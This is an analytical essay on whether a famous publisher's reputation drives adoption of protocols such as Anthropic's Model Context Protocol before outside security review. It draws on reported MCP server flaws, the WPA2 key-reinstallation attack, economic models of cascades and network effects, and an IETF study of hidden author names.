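# How a Publisher's Reputation Speeds the Adoption of Protocols Before Security Review

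## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A protocol is an agreed set of messages and rules by which separate programs communicate. Email, the web and Wi-Fi all run on protocols. Anyone can write a new one, but it is of little use until other people build on it. A publisher's reputation can help with that, because developers who know nothing about the protocol may know a good deal about the company behind it. But when a well-known company or developer publishes a protocol, others may adopt it because of the name, before anyone outside has looked hard for security flaws.

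Suppose a developer works at a small firm that sells accounting software, and the firm's customers want to ask an AI assistant about their invoices. A famous AI company has just published a protocol for connecting assistants to outside data, and the developer has until Friday to decide whether to build on it. The AI company provides a specification, which says what a program must do to follow the protocol, and a reference implementation, which is working code that shows how to use the protocol and that people often copy. It also provides a software development kit (SDK), a code library for building on the protocol. With the SDK, the job would take perhaps two days.

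The company's announcement does not mention a security review, which is a systematic search for flaws in design and code by people who did not write them. The developer could wait for a review, but nobody has promised one, and a competitor has already announced support.

If enough developers adopt the protocol, it becomes a de facto standard, meaning that most of a field uses it although no standards body has required or approved it. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) applies that term to MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

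### Where the flaw lies

How much harm a flaw does depends heavily on where it is. SQL injection is an old, well-understood example. A program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so a user who types database commands can get the program to run them.

Some flaws affect only one program. One example is an injection flaw in sqlite-mcp, a small MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through MCP. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 28 April 2026 and lists a fix as written but not yet released. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Sqlite-Mcp package* (2026) identifies the single patch. Once the developer releases it, users can remove the flaw by installing the new version.

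Anthropic's own SQLite server, a reference implementation, had the same kind of flaw. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. When Trend Micro reported the flaw, Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope. It planned no patch, so each owner of a copy has to find and fix the flaw. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies are probably in production. The number of copies doesn't establish this, since plenty sit unused, and Anthropic had said plainly that the code was not for production. Still, people learn from reference code, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) covers a similar discovery in code whose whole purpose was to show developers how to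 give AI agents safe access to source-code repositories.

A specification is flawed when a rule, or a missing rule, leaves even a program that follows it exposed. SQL injection is a different kind of flaw because no specification tells programmers to write it. MCP makes authorization optional, and the NSA paper finds that many implementations don't check identity. Such a program can comply fully with the specification and still accept requests from anyone. Fixing this requires the publisher to change the text and the SDK's maintainers to change the library, and then the owners of every client and server have to update. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, quotes Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python components, who conceded that many servers were late in adding authentication. Colvin also thought the whole process was moving "unbelievably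 fast compared to most protocols".

A review of programs can miss this last kind of flaw. Akamai, a network and security company, examined how about 300 official MCP servers communicate with the systems behind them and found vulnerabilities in the servers of three widely used projects. These findings are useful, but they don't establish whether the specification is sound.

### Borrowed credibility and premature adoption

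The developer with the Friday deadline trusts the protocol because they know the company makes good AI models. This is a clear case of borrowed credibility, which is trust in a new protocol based on its publisher's record at something else.

In early 2025, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, published an unusually frank essay on why MCP had won. The essay ranks the reasons roughly by importance, with the protocol's fit with the way AI agents already worked first, a "big backer" second, and Anthropic's standing as the AI company developers like best third. It attributes that standing to the popularity of Anthropic's Sonnet model. On this account, an equivalent standard from Cisco would have lost. Cisco makes networking equipment and has worked with protocols for decades, so if the essay is right, the reputation that mattered had little to do with protocol design.

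A very large company seems to have less motive to trap its users than a startup whose future depends on its standard. A large company's backing is therefore a reason to worry less about lock-in, the state in which changing or leaving a protocol is harder than living with its faults. But it is not evidence that the protocol is secure.

Premature adoption is the use of a protocol at a scale, or with stakes, that its security review so far does not cover.

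Whether trust in a protocol is borrowed and whether its adoption is premature are separate questions. Suppose a group of cryptographers with a long record of sound work publishes a protocol for encrypted messages. Developers who trust the protocol because of that record are relying on the group's past work in the same field, so the trust isn't borrowed. But adoption would still be premature if banks moved payments onto the protocol in its first month, before it had been reviewed enough for such high stakes. The group's record makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule one out.

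If only hobbyists use a protocol with a glaring flaw, and only to switch lamps on and off, the protocol is bad but its adoption is not premature, because almost nothing depends on it. That can change even if the protocol stays the same. The NSA paper gives the example of a trivial server that reports the weather for a location. Someone deploys it without restrictions, and later someone reuses it to handle data about the people or assets at that location. MCP's uses grew in a similar way. Olvera recounts that Anthropic designed it to let one desktop application reach local files and simple tools.

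Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, call a protocol "wildly successful" when its use far exceeds the purpose or scale its designers had in mind. Wild success probably tends to lead to premature adoption, in which a protocol's use goes beyond what has been reviewed, because early reviewers can only examine the uses they foresee.

Expert review can miss a serious flaw, as it did with WPA2, which secured practically all protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017. A device joining such a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) notes that researchers had proved this handshake secure in 2005 and that more than a decade had passed without an attack, then presents one. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. A device that receives it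 twice installs the same key twice, which resets the counter that keeps encrypted packets distinct. An attacker who provokes the reset can decrypt traffic. The 2005 proof correctly established that the key stays secret, but it did not model when a device installs the key.

It makes more sense to judge whether adoption was premature by what a competent reviewer would have known to check at the time than to read the definition literally. Every review leaves something out, so on a literal reading all adoption is premature and the term is useless. Those years of WPA2 use would count as premature, for example, because the review did not cover key installation. Under the competent-reviewer standard they would not, though adopting a protocol that carries financial records with no required check on who is asking for them still would.

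### Four links

The claim bundles together four assertions, and each could fail while the others stand.

1. The publisher's name raises attention and adoption.
2. Adoption outruns security review.
3. Installed use makes flaws harder to remove.
4. A lesser name, or an earlier review, would have reduced the harm.

The first link is causal. The best evidence for it would be an experiment in which people judge the same work under different names, or under none. If the work is a scientific paper or a code change, the result still has to carry over to protocols. Comparisons between protocols from famous and obscure publishers stay closer to the subject, but such publishers differ in much more than their names. Testimony is weaker again. The Latent Space essay explains a success that its author could already see, and it contains an awkward fact for its own thesis. Interest in MCP faded after the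 launch and revived only around a conference workshop in late February 2025. Anthropic's name had been on the protocol the whole time, so the name alone cannot account for the revival. (It may still have filled the workshop.)

Dated histories are the natural evidence for the second link. The NSA says explicitly in its paper that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, released an MCP server in May 2025 and tells customers that it is still assessing the risks, though it also presents the server as something to experiment with. Both examples fit the second link, but neither supports the first, because a useful protocol from an unknown developer could also spread faster than reviewers could assess it.

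Repair records and scans of running systems bear on the third link. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found an injection flaw in another of Anthropic's reference servers, one for the Postgres database. The package was still being downloaded 21,000 times a week in August 2025, after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Automated systems make many such downloads, so the figure does not measure the number of users, but it does show that the old code was still in circulation. WPA2 is evidence on the other side. It had an enormous installed base, yet manufacturers could patch a device without cutting it off from unpatched ones. Thaler and Aboba likewise observe that flawed protocols can thrive if they are extensible enough to be fixed in later revisions. The number of users is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how hard a protocol is to repair. Much depends on whether both ends of a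 connection have to change together.

The fourth link is the hardest to support because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Close comparisons help, and so does asking whether early reviewers catch that kind of flaw. Even then, finding a flaw early may change little. Anthropic released the Postgres server on 19 November 2024, and according to Datadog, a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Anthropic corrected the source code six months after that, but the package people download remained unpatched. The delay was in the repair, so an earlier review could hardly have helped. Scans also can't establish harm, because they count exposed systems rather than losses.

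If the second and third links hold but the first fails, the problem is fast adoption in general, and precautions aimed at famous publishers would miss much of it.

### Rival explanations

Usefulness, timing, a free licence and ready-made code might each explain rapid adoption without any help from the publisher's name.

Usefulness is the obvious alternative explanation for MCP's quick adoption. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools takes 1,000 separate connectors if programmers join each pair by hand, but only 110 pieces of software with a shared protocol. Timing is another possible explanation. Colvin told Olvera that when MCP arrived, developers already had plenty of agents but no easy way to connect them to anything. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* credits the protocol's quick growth to its openness from the start. Anthropic also launched it with SDKs in two programming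 languages and 19 reference servers, by Latent Space's count.

Thaler and Aboba provide the strongest support for these rival explanations. After reviewing eight case studies for the board that oversees the internet's technical architecture, they concluded that initial success depends most on whether a protocol meets a real need and benefits early adopters before everyone else joins in. When competing proposals are otherwise comparable, open code and open specifications help determine which one succeeds. Security did not seem to affect initial success. WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption scheme, misused its cipher but still spread because it offered some protection when there was no alternative.

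Thaler and Aboba do not list the publisher's fame among their success factors. This should lower confidence in the first link, but only somewhat, because they did not set out to measure reputation and so their results could not have shown its effect. They also advise designers to ask whether "high-profile customers" are ready to deploy, which leaves room for the adopters' reputation to matter.

The rival explanations are also hard to separate from the publisher's reputation. A rich company can pay engineers to write 19 servers. If developers adopted the protocol for those servers, the company's resources explain the adoption, not its reputation, but an outside observer can't easily tell the two apart. An unknown publisher with equally good code, or a famous one that released only a document, would make a more informative comparison.

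### Four dates

Comparing cases requires the same measurements for each, and four dates will serve.

- **Release** is the day the publisher makes the specification or the code public.
- **Wide adoption** is the point at which large organisations independent of the publisher commit to the protocol in their own products.
- **First substantial outside security analysis** is the earliest public work in which people unconnected with the publisher examine the protocol's design systematically.
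- **Fix in the specification** is the day the publisher changes the text to address the flaw in question.

Only the date of wide adoption is easy to establish. For MCP, a reasonable marker is spring 2025, when OpenAI and Google announced support within four weeks of each other, according to Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*. Announcements come before actual use, so a date based on them tends to be too early, which makes the wait for review look longer.

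The third date needs a firm rule because more than one paper claims to be first. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025) calls itself the first academic survey to systematize MCP's risks. A month later, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) presented itself as the first security analysis of the MCP specification, though it cites a 2025 study of MCP attacks by the security company Palo Alto Networks and an academic security benchmark from August 2025. Under the rule above, an analysis of the design counts even if it appeared on a company's website, but a report of a bug in one server does not, however early it came.

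The test of the second link is the time between a protocol's wide adoption and its outside analysis. If the analysis came first, the link fails for that case. Counting from release would mislead because researchers prefer popular targets. A famous publisher may well bring the analysis forward, while an obscure protocol waits for years or never gets one, but even an early analysis can come after wide adoption.

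The time between wide adoption and the fix is evidence about the third link, but it can be hard to measure. If the flaw is in copied code, the specification may not need to change, in which case the fourth date stays blank. If the specification does change, the date marks only the start of the repair, because every existing program still has to adopt the change.

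## Why skipping review can be a reasonable choice: economic and sociological models

The developer with the Friday deadline could spend one of the remaining days looking for flaws in the protocol. That day is well spent only if something the developer might find would change the decision to adopt it. If the developer already strongly trusts the company's reputation, a worrying finding from a quick inspection may not outweigh that trust. In that case the developer will adopt the protocol either way, and might as well skip the inspection.

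### Informational cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how a whole population can enter an informational cascade, a run of choices in which each person follows earlier people's choices and ignores their own evidence. In the basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues.

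The first person follows their own clue. The second can work out that clue from the first person's choice, and if their own clue points the other way, the two cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third should adopt even with a bad clue, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one clue. But the third person would have adopted whatever their clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from that adoption and faces the same choice as the third. Everyone after that adopts too, based on at most two clues.

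In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives an example in which 100 diners choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Ninety-nine diners have private clues that favour B, but the one whose clue favours A chooses first and picks A. The second diner's clue cancels the first's, leaving only the 51 percent chance to go on, so the second diner also picks A. Everyone else does the same, although the 100 clues together make it practically certain that B is better.

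A publisher's reputation can play the part of that 51 percent, and it can be much stronger. Suppose a developer's own inspection gives the right answer with probability q = 0.7, whether the protocol is sound or flawed. The publisher's name gives a prior probability p that the protocol is sound. With p = 0.8, a bad inspection can come about in two ways:

- The protocol is sound and the inspection is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
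- The protocol is flawed and the inspection is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The probability that the protocol is sound after a bad inspection result is therefore 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If adopting a sound protocol gains as much as adopting a flawed one loses, the developer should adopt whenever this probability is above one half. So the developer adopts despite the bad result, and so would every developer after them. Since they would all adopt whatever their inspections found, nobody can learn the results from their choices.

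With an unknown publisher and p = 0.5, the same bad inspection leaves a probability of 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and the developer declines. In general, the developer adopts despite a bad inspection if p(1 − q) is greater than (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q, meaning that the publisher's name is a more reliable guide than the inspection.

In their 2021 survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues observe that a basketball star's choice of athletic shoes is an expert endorsement, but that such endorsements may be less persuasive for unrelated products. By the same reasoning, a record of building good AI models should raise p by less than a record of designing secure protocols. A developer who doesn't make that adjustment overestimates p and can't rely on the result, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

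A publisher's name can lead developers to worse choices even when it is a more accurate guide than their own inspections. Suppose that half of all new protocols are sound, that each developer's inspection gives the right answer with probability q, and that developers can see each other's choices but not each other's inspections. The survey's formula gives the chance that they eventually settle on the right choice as q(q + 1)/(2(1 − q + q²)), which is about 0.75 when q is 0.7. If developers also see the publisher's name, and the name gives the right answer 72 percent of the time, every developer follows it because 0.72 is higher than 0.7. Later developers then do slightly worse than they would have done without the name. If the name is right 80 percent of the time, they do better. They would do best by sharing their inspections, since enough independent inspections would almost always reveal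 the right choice.

With p = 0.8, two bad inspections are enough to lower the probability of soundness to 0.072/0.17, or about 0.42. Two developers who each found something worrying, and who would each have adopted alone, should therefore both decline if they share their results. The inspections must be independent, so two people running the same scanner count as one inspection. This is what Bikhchandani and colleagues mean when they call cascades fragile. They prove that a public signal weaker than one person's private clue can be enough to break a long-standing cascade, because even millions of imitators add nothing to the evidence that started it.

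### Unequal gains and losses

The rule p > q depends on gains and losses being equal. If a developer gains G from a sound protocol and loses L from a flawed one, they should adopt a protocol only when the probability that it is sound is above L/(G + L).

If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 0.75. After a bad inspection, the probability for the famous publisher's protocol is 0.63, so the developer declines. After a good inspection it is about 0.90, so the developer adopts. The inspection is now worth doing because its result changes the decision. If the loss is more than about nine times the gain, even a good inspection isn't enough to justify adoption. A bank considering the protocol for payments should refuse it until somebody does a much better review.

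The developer is less careful than before when the loss is small. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the threshold is 0.2, and the developer should adopt even an unknown publisher's protocol after a bad inspection.

L is the loss to the person who decides. If a leak of invoices would hurt the accounting firm's customers far more than the firm, the firm's L may be small although the total harm is large. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an example from cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American rule gave banks a reason to spend their security money well, and they suffered much less fraud than banks in the other countries although they spent less.

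### Who pays for a review

All this assumes that inspections are free. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider the case where each person has to pay for their clue. In the basic model, nobody after the first person pays, however low the price. The second person's clue could at most cancel what the first person's choice revealed, so copying would still be at least as good as not copying. With a prior of 0.8 and an inspection that is right 70 percent of the time, even the first developer has no reason to pay.

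A thorough professional review is another matter, because it can be accurate enough to change the decision. But it is expensive. Reviewing pays for a single adopter only if

(1 − p) × chance of finding the flaw × loss > cost of the review.

Suppose p, the probability that the protocol has no flaw, is 0.95. A review costs 5,000 dollars and has an even chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and the flaw would cost the adopter 100,000 dollars. The expected benefit of the review is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 2,500 dollars, which is less than its cost, so the adopter should skip it.

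A thousand such adopters would together gain 2.5 million dollars from the same review, or 500 times its cost. Even three of them could split the bill and come out ahead. But each would prefer that somebody else paid, since a published finding is free to everyone who reads it. The 2.5 million figure is optimistic because it requires every adopter to hear about the flaw in time and avoid the whole loss.

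A publisher's good reputation raises p, and a review is worth buying only when p is below the break-even point of 0.9. At p = 0.85, the expected benefit of a review to one adopter is 7,500 dollars, so it is worth buying. At p = 0.95, it isn't. A good reputation can therefore stop people from reviewing a protocol even though it gives them no information about the particular flaw. If the publisher's protocols are in fact sound 95 percent of the time, each adopter's decision to skip review is correct, but in the remaining 5 percent of cases a thousand adopters are exposed at once.

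An adopter with 10 million dollars at stake still has an expected benefit of 250,000 dollars from a review, so it should pay for one without waiting for anyone else. On these numbers, reviews will come from adopters with a lot to lose, or from people who are rewarded in some other way, such as academics and security companies looking for publicity. A large adopter may not publish what it finds, and may simply fix its own copy.

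People are especially reluctant to pay for protection that benefits others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

### Network effects and lock-in

In the cascade model, other people's choices matter only because those people might know something. With protocols, their choices also matter directly, because a connector is useless without something at the other end. Protocols therefore have network effects, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them.

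Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe a buyer who will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network the buyer expects to have y users. Buyers have to choose before they know how big each network will be. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which buyers' expectations turn out to be correct, and find that there can be several. Even when rival firms have identical costs and equally good products, one can end up with the whole market simply because buyers expected it to.

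When the rival products are incompatible, the market can have a single winner if v(A) is at least A, where A is the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network. (In the model's units, A can be a number of buyers as well as a price.) This outcome is more likely when A is low, and A is close to zero for a protocol that nobody else supports.

So a developer might doubt that a protocol is secure and adopt it anyway, because they expect everyone else to adopt it. The publisher's name can then be a good predictor of the protocol's popularity even if it doesn't predict its quality. Katz and Shapiro later gave the IBM PC as an example, in a 1994 passage quoted by the teaching site Living Economics. They attribute the machine's success partly to buyers' confidence that a product with IBM's reputation behind it would succeed. They call this "casual observation", so it is only weak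 evidence.

One of their results fits open protocols badly. In their 1985 model, firms with good reputations or large networks tend to oppose compatibility because it lets smaller rivals share the benefit of the large network. Yet the companies discussed here publish protocols that any competitor may use. Perhaps they make their money from another product and expect wide use of the protocol to help sell it. The model has no such second product, so it would need changes to apply to such a company.

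Users find it hard to leave an established network. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) consider a market whose users can move to a new standard only gradually. The first to move bear more than their share of the disruption, because for a while they are incompatible with almost everyone. This can produce "excess inertia", in which users stay with an old standard that they would have been better off leaving together. The opposite danger is "excess momentum", in which users switch too readily because they have little reason to consider those they leave stranded.

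A security fix can put users in the same position. If the fixed version of a protocol is incompatible with the old one, the first company to install it becomes safer but loses contact with customers who still use the old one. The WPA2 patches avoided this problem because they were compatible with unpatched devices.

Bikhchandani and colleagues list 1989 work by W. Brian Arthur, an economist usually associated with lock-in, among the studies of benefits that grow with the number of users. They say these benefits can drive a better technology to extinction. They also note that conformity based on such benefits becomes more robust with each new user, while a cascade with a million followers is as easy to break as one with ten. If a protocol's adoption begins as a cascade and ends as lock-in, one credible report of a flaw could turn people away early on, but mostly can't later.

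Stephen Margolis, who wrote much of the best-known criticism of this literature with Stan Liebowitz, argues that economists modelled network externalities badly and applied the idea too widely. On this view, ownership and contracts can often solve the problem, because someone who owns a network profits from its value and so has a reason to look after it. This objection is fair where an owner can charge for access, but it has less force for a protocol that everyone may use for free, because its publisher collects only a small part of what a review would be worth to the users.

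### Shipping first and securing later

The publisher's own incentives don't obviously favour an early review either. Anderson (2001) argues that insecurity results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. Information technology markets often have network effects, high fixed costs with low costs per copy, and high switching costs for customers. These features all tend to leave one dominant firm, so entering the market early is extremely important. Anderson sums up the resulting policy, often attributed to Microsoft, as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

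Besides haste, the owner of a new platform has a commercial reason to leave security optional, because the owner needs other companies to build on the platform and mandatory security makes their work harder. Anderson's example is Windows, where application developers could easily bypass the access controls, or ran their programs with such broad privileges that the controls hardly mattered. Strict controls would have made the platform less attractive to the developers its owner most needed. MCP's optional authorization looks like a similar trade-off, though the theory doesn't establish why its designers chose it. Thaler and Aboba's finding that security did not seem to affect a protocol's initial success is what one would expect if Anderson is right.

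Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrows George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth 3,000 dollars each and 100 bad ones worth 1,000 dollars each. Only the sellers know which cars are good. Buyers start by offering 2,000 dollars, the average value, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to 1,000 dollars. If developers can't tell a carefully reviewed protocol from a careless one, they won't wait longer or pay more for it, and its publisher gets no return on the money spent on review.

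Reputation might rescue such a market by giving buyers something they can see. According to Anderson, though, managers often choose products they know to be inferior or even defective, because buying from a well-known supplier makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. Such a manager may estimate p accurately but not care much about it. Better information about flaws wouldn't change the manager's choice unless it also made the supplier's reputation a less convincing excuse.

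### Status and attention

The economic models start when a developer is already considering a protocol. But there are far more new protocols than anyone has time to consider, and most get no attention. Sociologists have studied how a name affects what gets attention.

In 1968 Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which prominent scientists get more and more recognition while people undervalue the work of lesser-known ones. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009), which describes a study of how hidden names affect proposals for internet standards, retells a story from Merton's paper. A committee rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, from which his name was missing, as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found that the paper had merits after all.

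Merton thought that readers also take special care over an eminent scholar's work, and so get more out of it. With protocols, the extra attention can improve the protocol itself, because people report bugs, ask questions and suggest changes. Some of these people may be security researchers, so we can't tell from the Matthew effect whether adopters or reviewers will arrive first.

In a 1993 study of status in markets, Joel Podolny ranked investment banks by their position in the advertisements that announce new securities, and found that higher-ranked banks had a wider margin between cost and price. Podolny also argued that people rely on status most when they are most uncertain about quality. People know least about a protocol's quality on the day of its release, when there are no deployments to look at and no record of attacks. If Podolny is right, the publisher's name should have the most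 influence then, and less as evidence accumulates.

Simcoe and Waguespack distinguish between sensible and unfair reliance on status. If high-status people really do produce better work on average, status is a useful filter that takes little effort to apply, although it will sometimes hurt a good outsider. Alternatively, status may be a privilege, with people simply holding those who have it to a lower standard. Status can also last longer than its justification. For example, a company's early products may have earned it a reputation for careful engineering that its current teams no longer deserve.

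### Reputation as a bond

A publisher with a valuable reputation has a reason to review its own work before release. Its reputation acts as a bond that it forfeits if the work turns out to be bad.

In the earlier example, a review was worth only 2,500 dollars to one adopter. Suppose the publisher would lose 20 million dollars in future business if a serious flaw came to light. With the same 5 percent chance of a flaw and the same 50 percent chance that the review finds it, the review is worth 500,000 dollars to the publisher, or 100 times what it costs, so the publisher should pay for it. Developers who understand this can reasonably trust the protocol more, even if the publisher has never designed one before. An unknown publisher doesn't have that much future business to lose. If all famous publishers paid for these reviews, most of the worry about borrowed credibility would go away.

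The strength of the bond depends on how much a flaw would harm the publisher. Customers who buy a company's AI models may not leave because of a flaw in its free protocol. People may instead blame the developer who built an insecure server, often rightly. When Trend Micro reported the flaw in Anthropic's SQLite server, Anthropic could answer that the code was an archived demonstration. Damage to the publisher's reputation may also come years after the reward for being first. The bond may also weaken as the publisher succeeds. The survey *Co-ordination and Lock-in* argues that, with network effects, established firms have little incentive to offer better deals if people base their expectations on things like past market share. Likewise, if developers will adopt its protocol anyway, a publisher has little incentive to review it more thoroughly.

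Outsiders also can't see an internal review unless the publisher shows it to them. A publisher could hire an independent evaluator, but Anderson describes problems with evaluations that vendors pay for. Under the Orange Book scheme, the American government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, which gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson was involved in a half-dozen or so disputed cases, and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them.

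As a side effect, the bond can also leave the publisher and adopters each relying on review that the other hasn't done. Adopters who believe that the publisher has reviewed the protocol will do less reviewing themselves, and the publisher may do less if it believes that thousands of outside developers will find the flaws in open code.

### What data could contradict

The models' predictions differ most after a credible public report of a flaw. If adoption is a cascade, new adoption should fall sharply, even if the protocol is already popular. If network effects sustain adoption, it will continue despite the report. Continued growth after several such reports would be strong evidence against the cascade explanation, though a cascade could still have decided which protocol won in the first place.

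Comparing adopters with different amounts to lose is another way to test the model of a careful, calculating adopter. If adopters bear their own losses, those with more to lose should review more and rely less on the publisher's name. If banks adopt a famous publisher's protocol as quickly as hobbyists do, and with as little checking, then either the banks don't expect to bear the losses or the model is wrong. Podolny's argument is also testable, because it implies that a famous name should help less once a protocol has a track record.

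Simcoe and Waguespack borrow another test from Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If people hold famous publishers to a lower standard, the adopted protocols from those publishers should be worse, on average, than the adopted protocols from obscure ones. If they are as good or better, the publisher's name was probably a useful guide. Quality is hard to measure, though, because researchers look harder at famous protocols, so a count of reported vulnerabilities will make those protocols seem worse than they are.

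A true cascade is hard to observe from outside because it requires that people had evidence against adopting and set it aside. Download counts don't record that evidence. They also leave out everyone who looked at a protocol and declined, which makes adoption look more unanimous than it was. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Duan, Gu and Whinston, who found that downloads of free software from CNET dropped steeply as a program fell in the popularity ranking, and who argue that cascades explain this better than several alternatives do. This is evidence that people follow other users, but a publisher's name is a different kind of signal. Developers also talk to each other and publish bug reports, so they know more about each other's reasons than people in the basic model do.

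People may also be worse at interpreting others' choices than the models assume. The survey describes a 2016 model by Bohren in which people mistake copied choices for independent ones, and so can become more certain of a wrong answer as the crowd grows. A rational follower would be no surer after 10,000 adoptions than after three. If developers mistake copying for independent judgment, a cascade may survive reports that should have ended it, and it will look like lock-in from outside.

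These models show that if a publisher's name makes developers confident enough, skipping review can be reasonable for each developer but bad for developers as a group. They don't supply a value for p. Only data can show whether a particular name made developers that confident, and adoption figures alone are not enough because they don't record why anyone adopted.

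## Experiments in which the author's name was hidden or changed

The clearest way to measure the effect of an author's name is to change the name and keep the work the same. Between 2000 and 2003, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer community of engineers who write many of the internet's protocols, accidentally did this.

Anyone can propose a protocol to the IETF by submitting a document called an Internet Draft. In those years the IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, so few engineers can have read more than a fraction of them. The IETF announced each draft in a short email with its title, its authors' names and a summary, but some emails replaced some of the names with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack used these emails to estimate how much a well-known name helps a proposal.

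### Hidden names at the IETF

Clerks typed the announcements by hand. They said they tried to include every name but used "et al." when they were busy, mostly just before one of the IETF's three yearly meetings. Their workload had nothing to do with how well known an author was, so the missing names were close to random. Clerks also sometimes left names out by mistake, without adding "et al.", and this seems to have had the same effect.

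The experiment was mild, because anyone who opened a draft could see all its authors listed on the front page.

Drafts finished in the rush before meetings may be worse, and busy readers may ignore them, so drafts with hidden names could still fail more often for reasons unrelated to the names. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much worse drafts did when "et al." hid an ordinary author's name, and subtracted this from how much worse drafts did when it hid a prominent one. The difference should be the effect of losing the prominent name. Prominent authors were those who had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job much like editing a journal.

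The main sample contains 3,719 individual drafts, which people submitted on their own initiative. A draft succeeded if the IETF published it in its official series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The simplest model in the 2009 working paper implies these publication rates:

| Authors | Names listed | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% |

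Drafts with a listed chair therefore had an advantage of about 10 points. When names were hidden, ordinary authors lost 5.1 points, which Simcoe and Waguespack attribute to the surge in new drafts, and chairs lost 11.7. They estimate that the chair's name accounted for the 6.6-point difference, or about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the published version of the study, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

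An effect of 6.6 percentage points is large for a few missing words in an email, but it is based on only 127 drafts whose announcements hid a chair's name, so it amounts to about eight publications. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 points.

The subtraction also assumes that the rush lowers everyone's chances by the same number of percentage points. Proportionally, ordinary authors lost more than nine-tenths of their chances and chairs only three-quarters. If a rush cuts everyone's chances by the same proportion, the table gives no evidence that a chair's name helped. A second model is less open to this objection. It measures prominence by the number of RFCs that a draft's authors had already published, and it allows for the date of the draft. From the model's baseline of 8.4 percent, hiding names cuts the chances of authors with two earlier RFCs by about 45 percent and the chances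 of authors with none by about 32 percent.

The figure for chairs is also sensitive to the choice of model. When Simcoe and Waguespack put both measures of prominence into one model with a full set of controls, the effect of hiding a chair's name falls from 6.6 points to 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of hiding the name of an author with a publication record hardly changes. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so the data can't separate the two measures very well, but the evidence that names matter is firmer than the evidence that a chair's title does.

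Readers who trusted a new draft because its author had already written several RFCs were relying on past work of the same kind. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about borrowed credibility, since it can't show how the IETF would have treated a draft from someone famous for something else.

### What the names brought

Simcoe and Waguespack also measured how much discussion each draft received. Drafts without a listed chair usually came up on 1.2 of the IETF's mailing lists. Drafts with one came up on about 0.7 more, and hiding the chair's name removed about 0.5 of that difference. Chairs' drafts also went through about 0.7 more versions, but nearly all of this difference disappeared when the announcement hid the name. Hiding names also seemed to reduce email replies, but this result was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

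So some of the attention a famous name attracted was criticism. People commented on the draft, and the authors revised it. A company's reputation could help in the same way when it releases a protocol. But an IETF draft had to get through this discussion before publication, whereas developers can install a company's SDK the day it comes out, even if no one has commented on the design. The study also has no data on deployment or security. Publication as an RFC doesn't mean that anyone uses a protocol, and the number of email replies is a poor measure of how many flaws people found.

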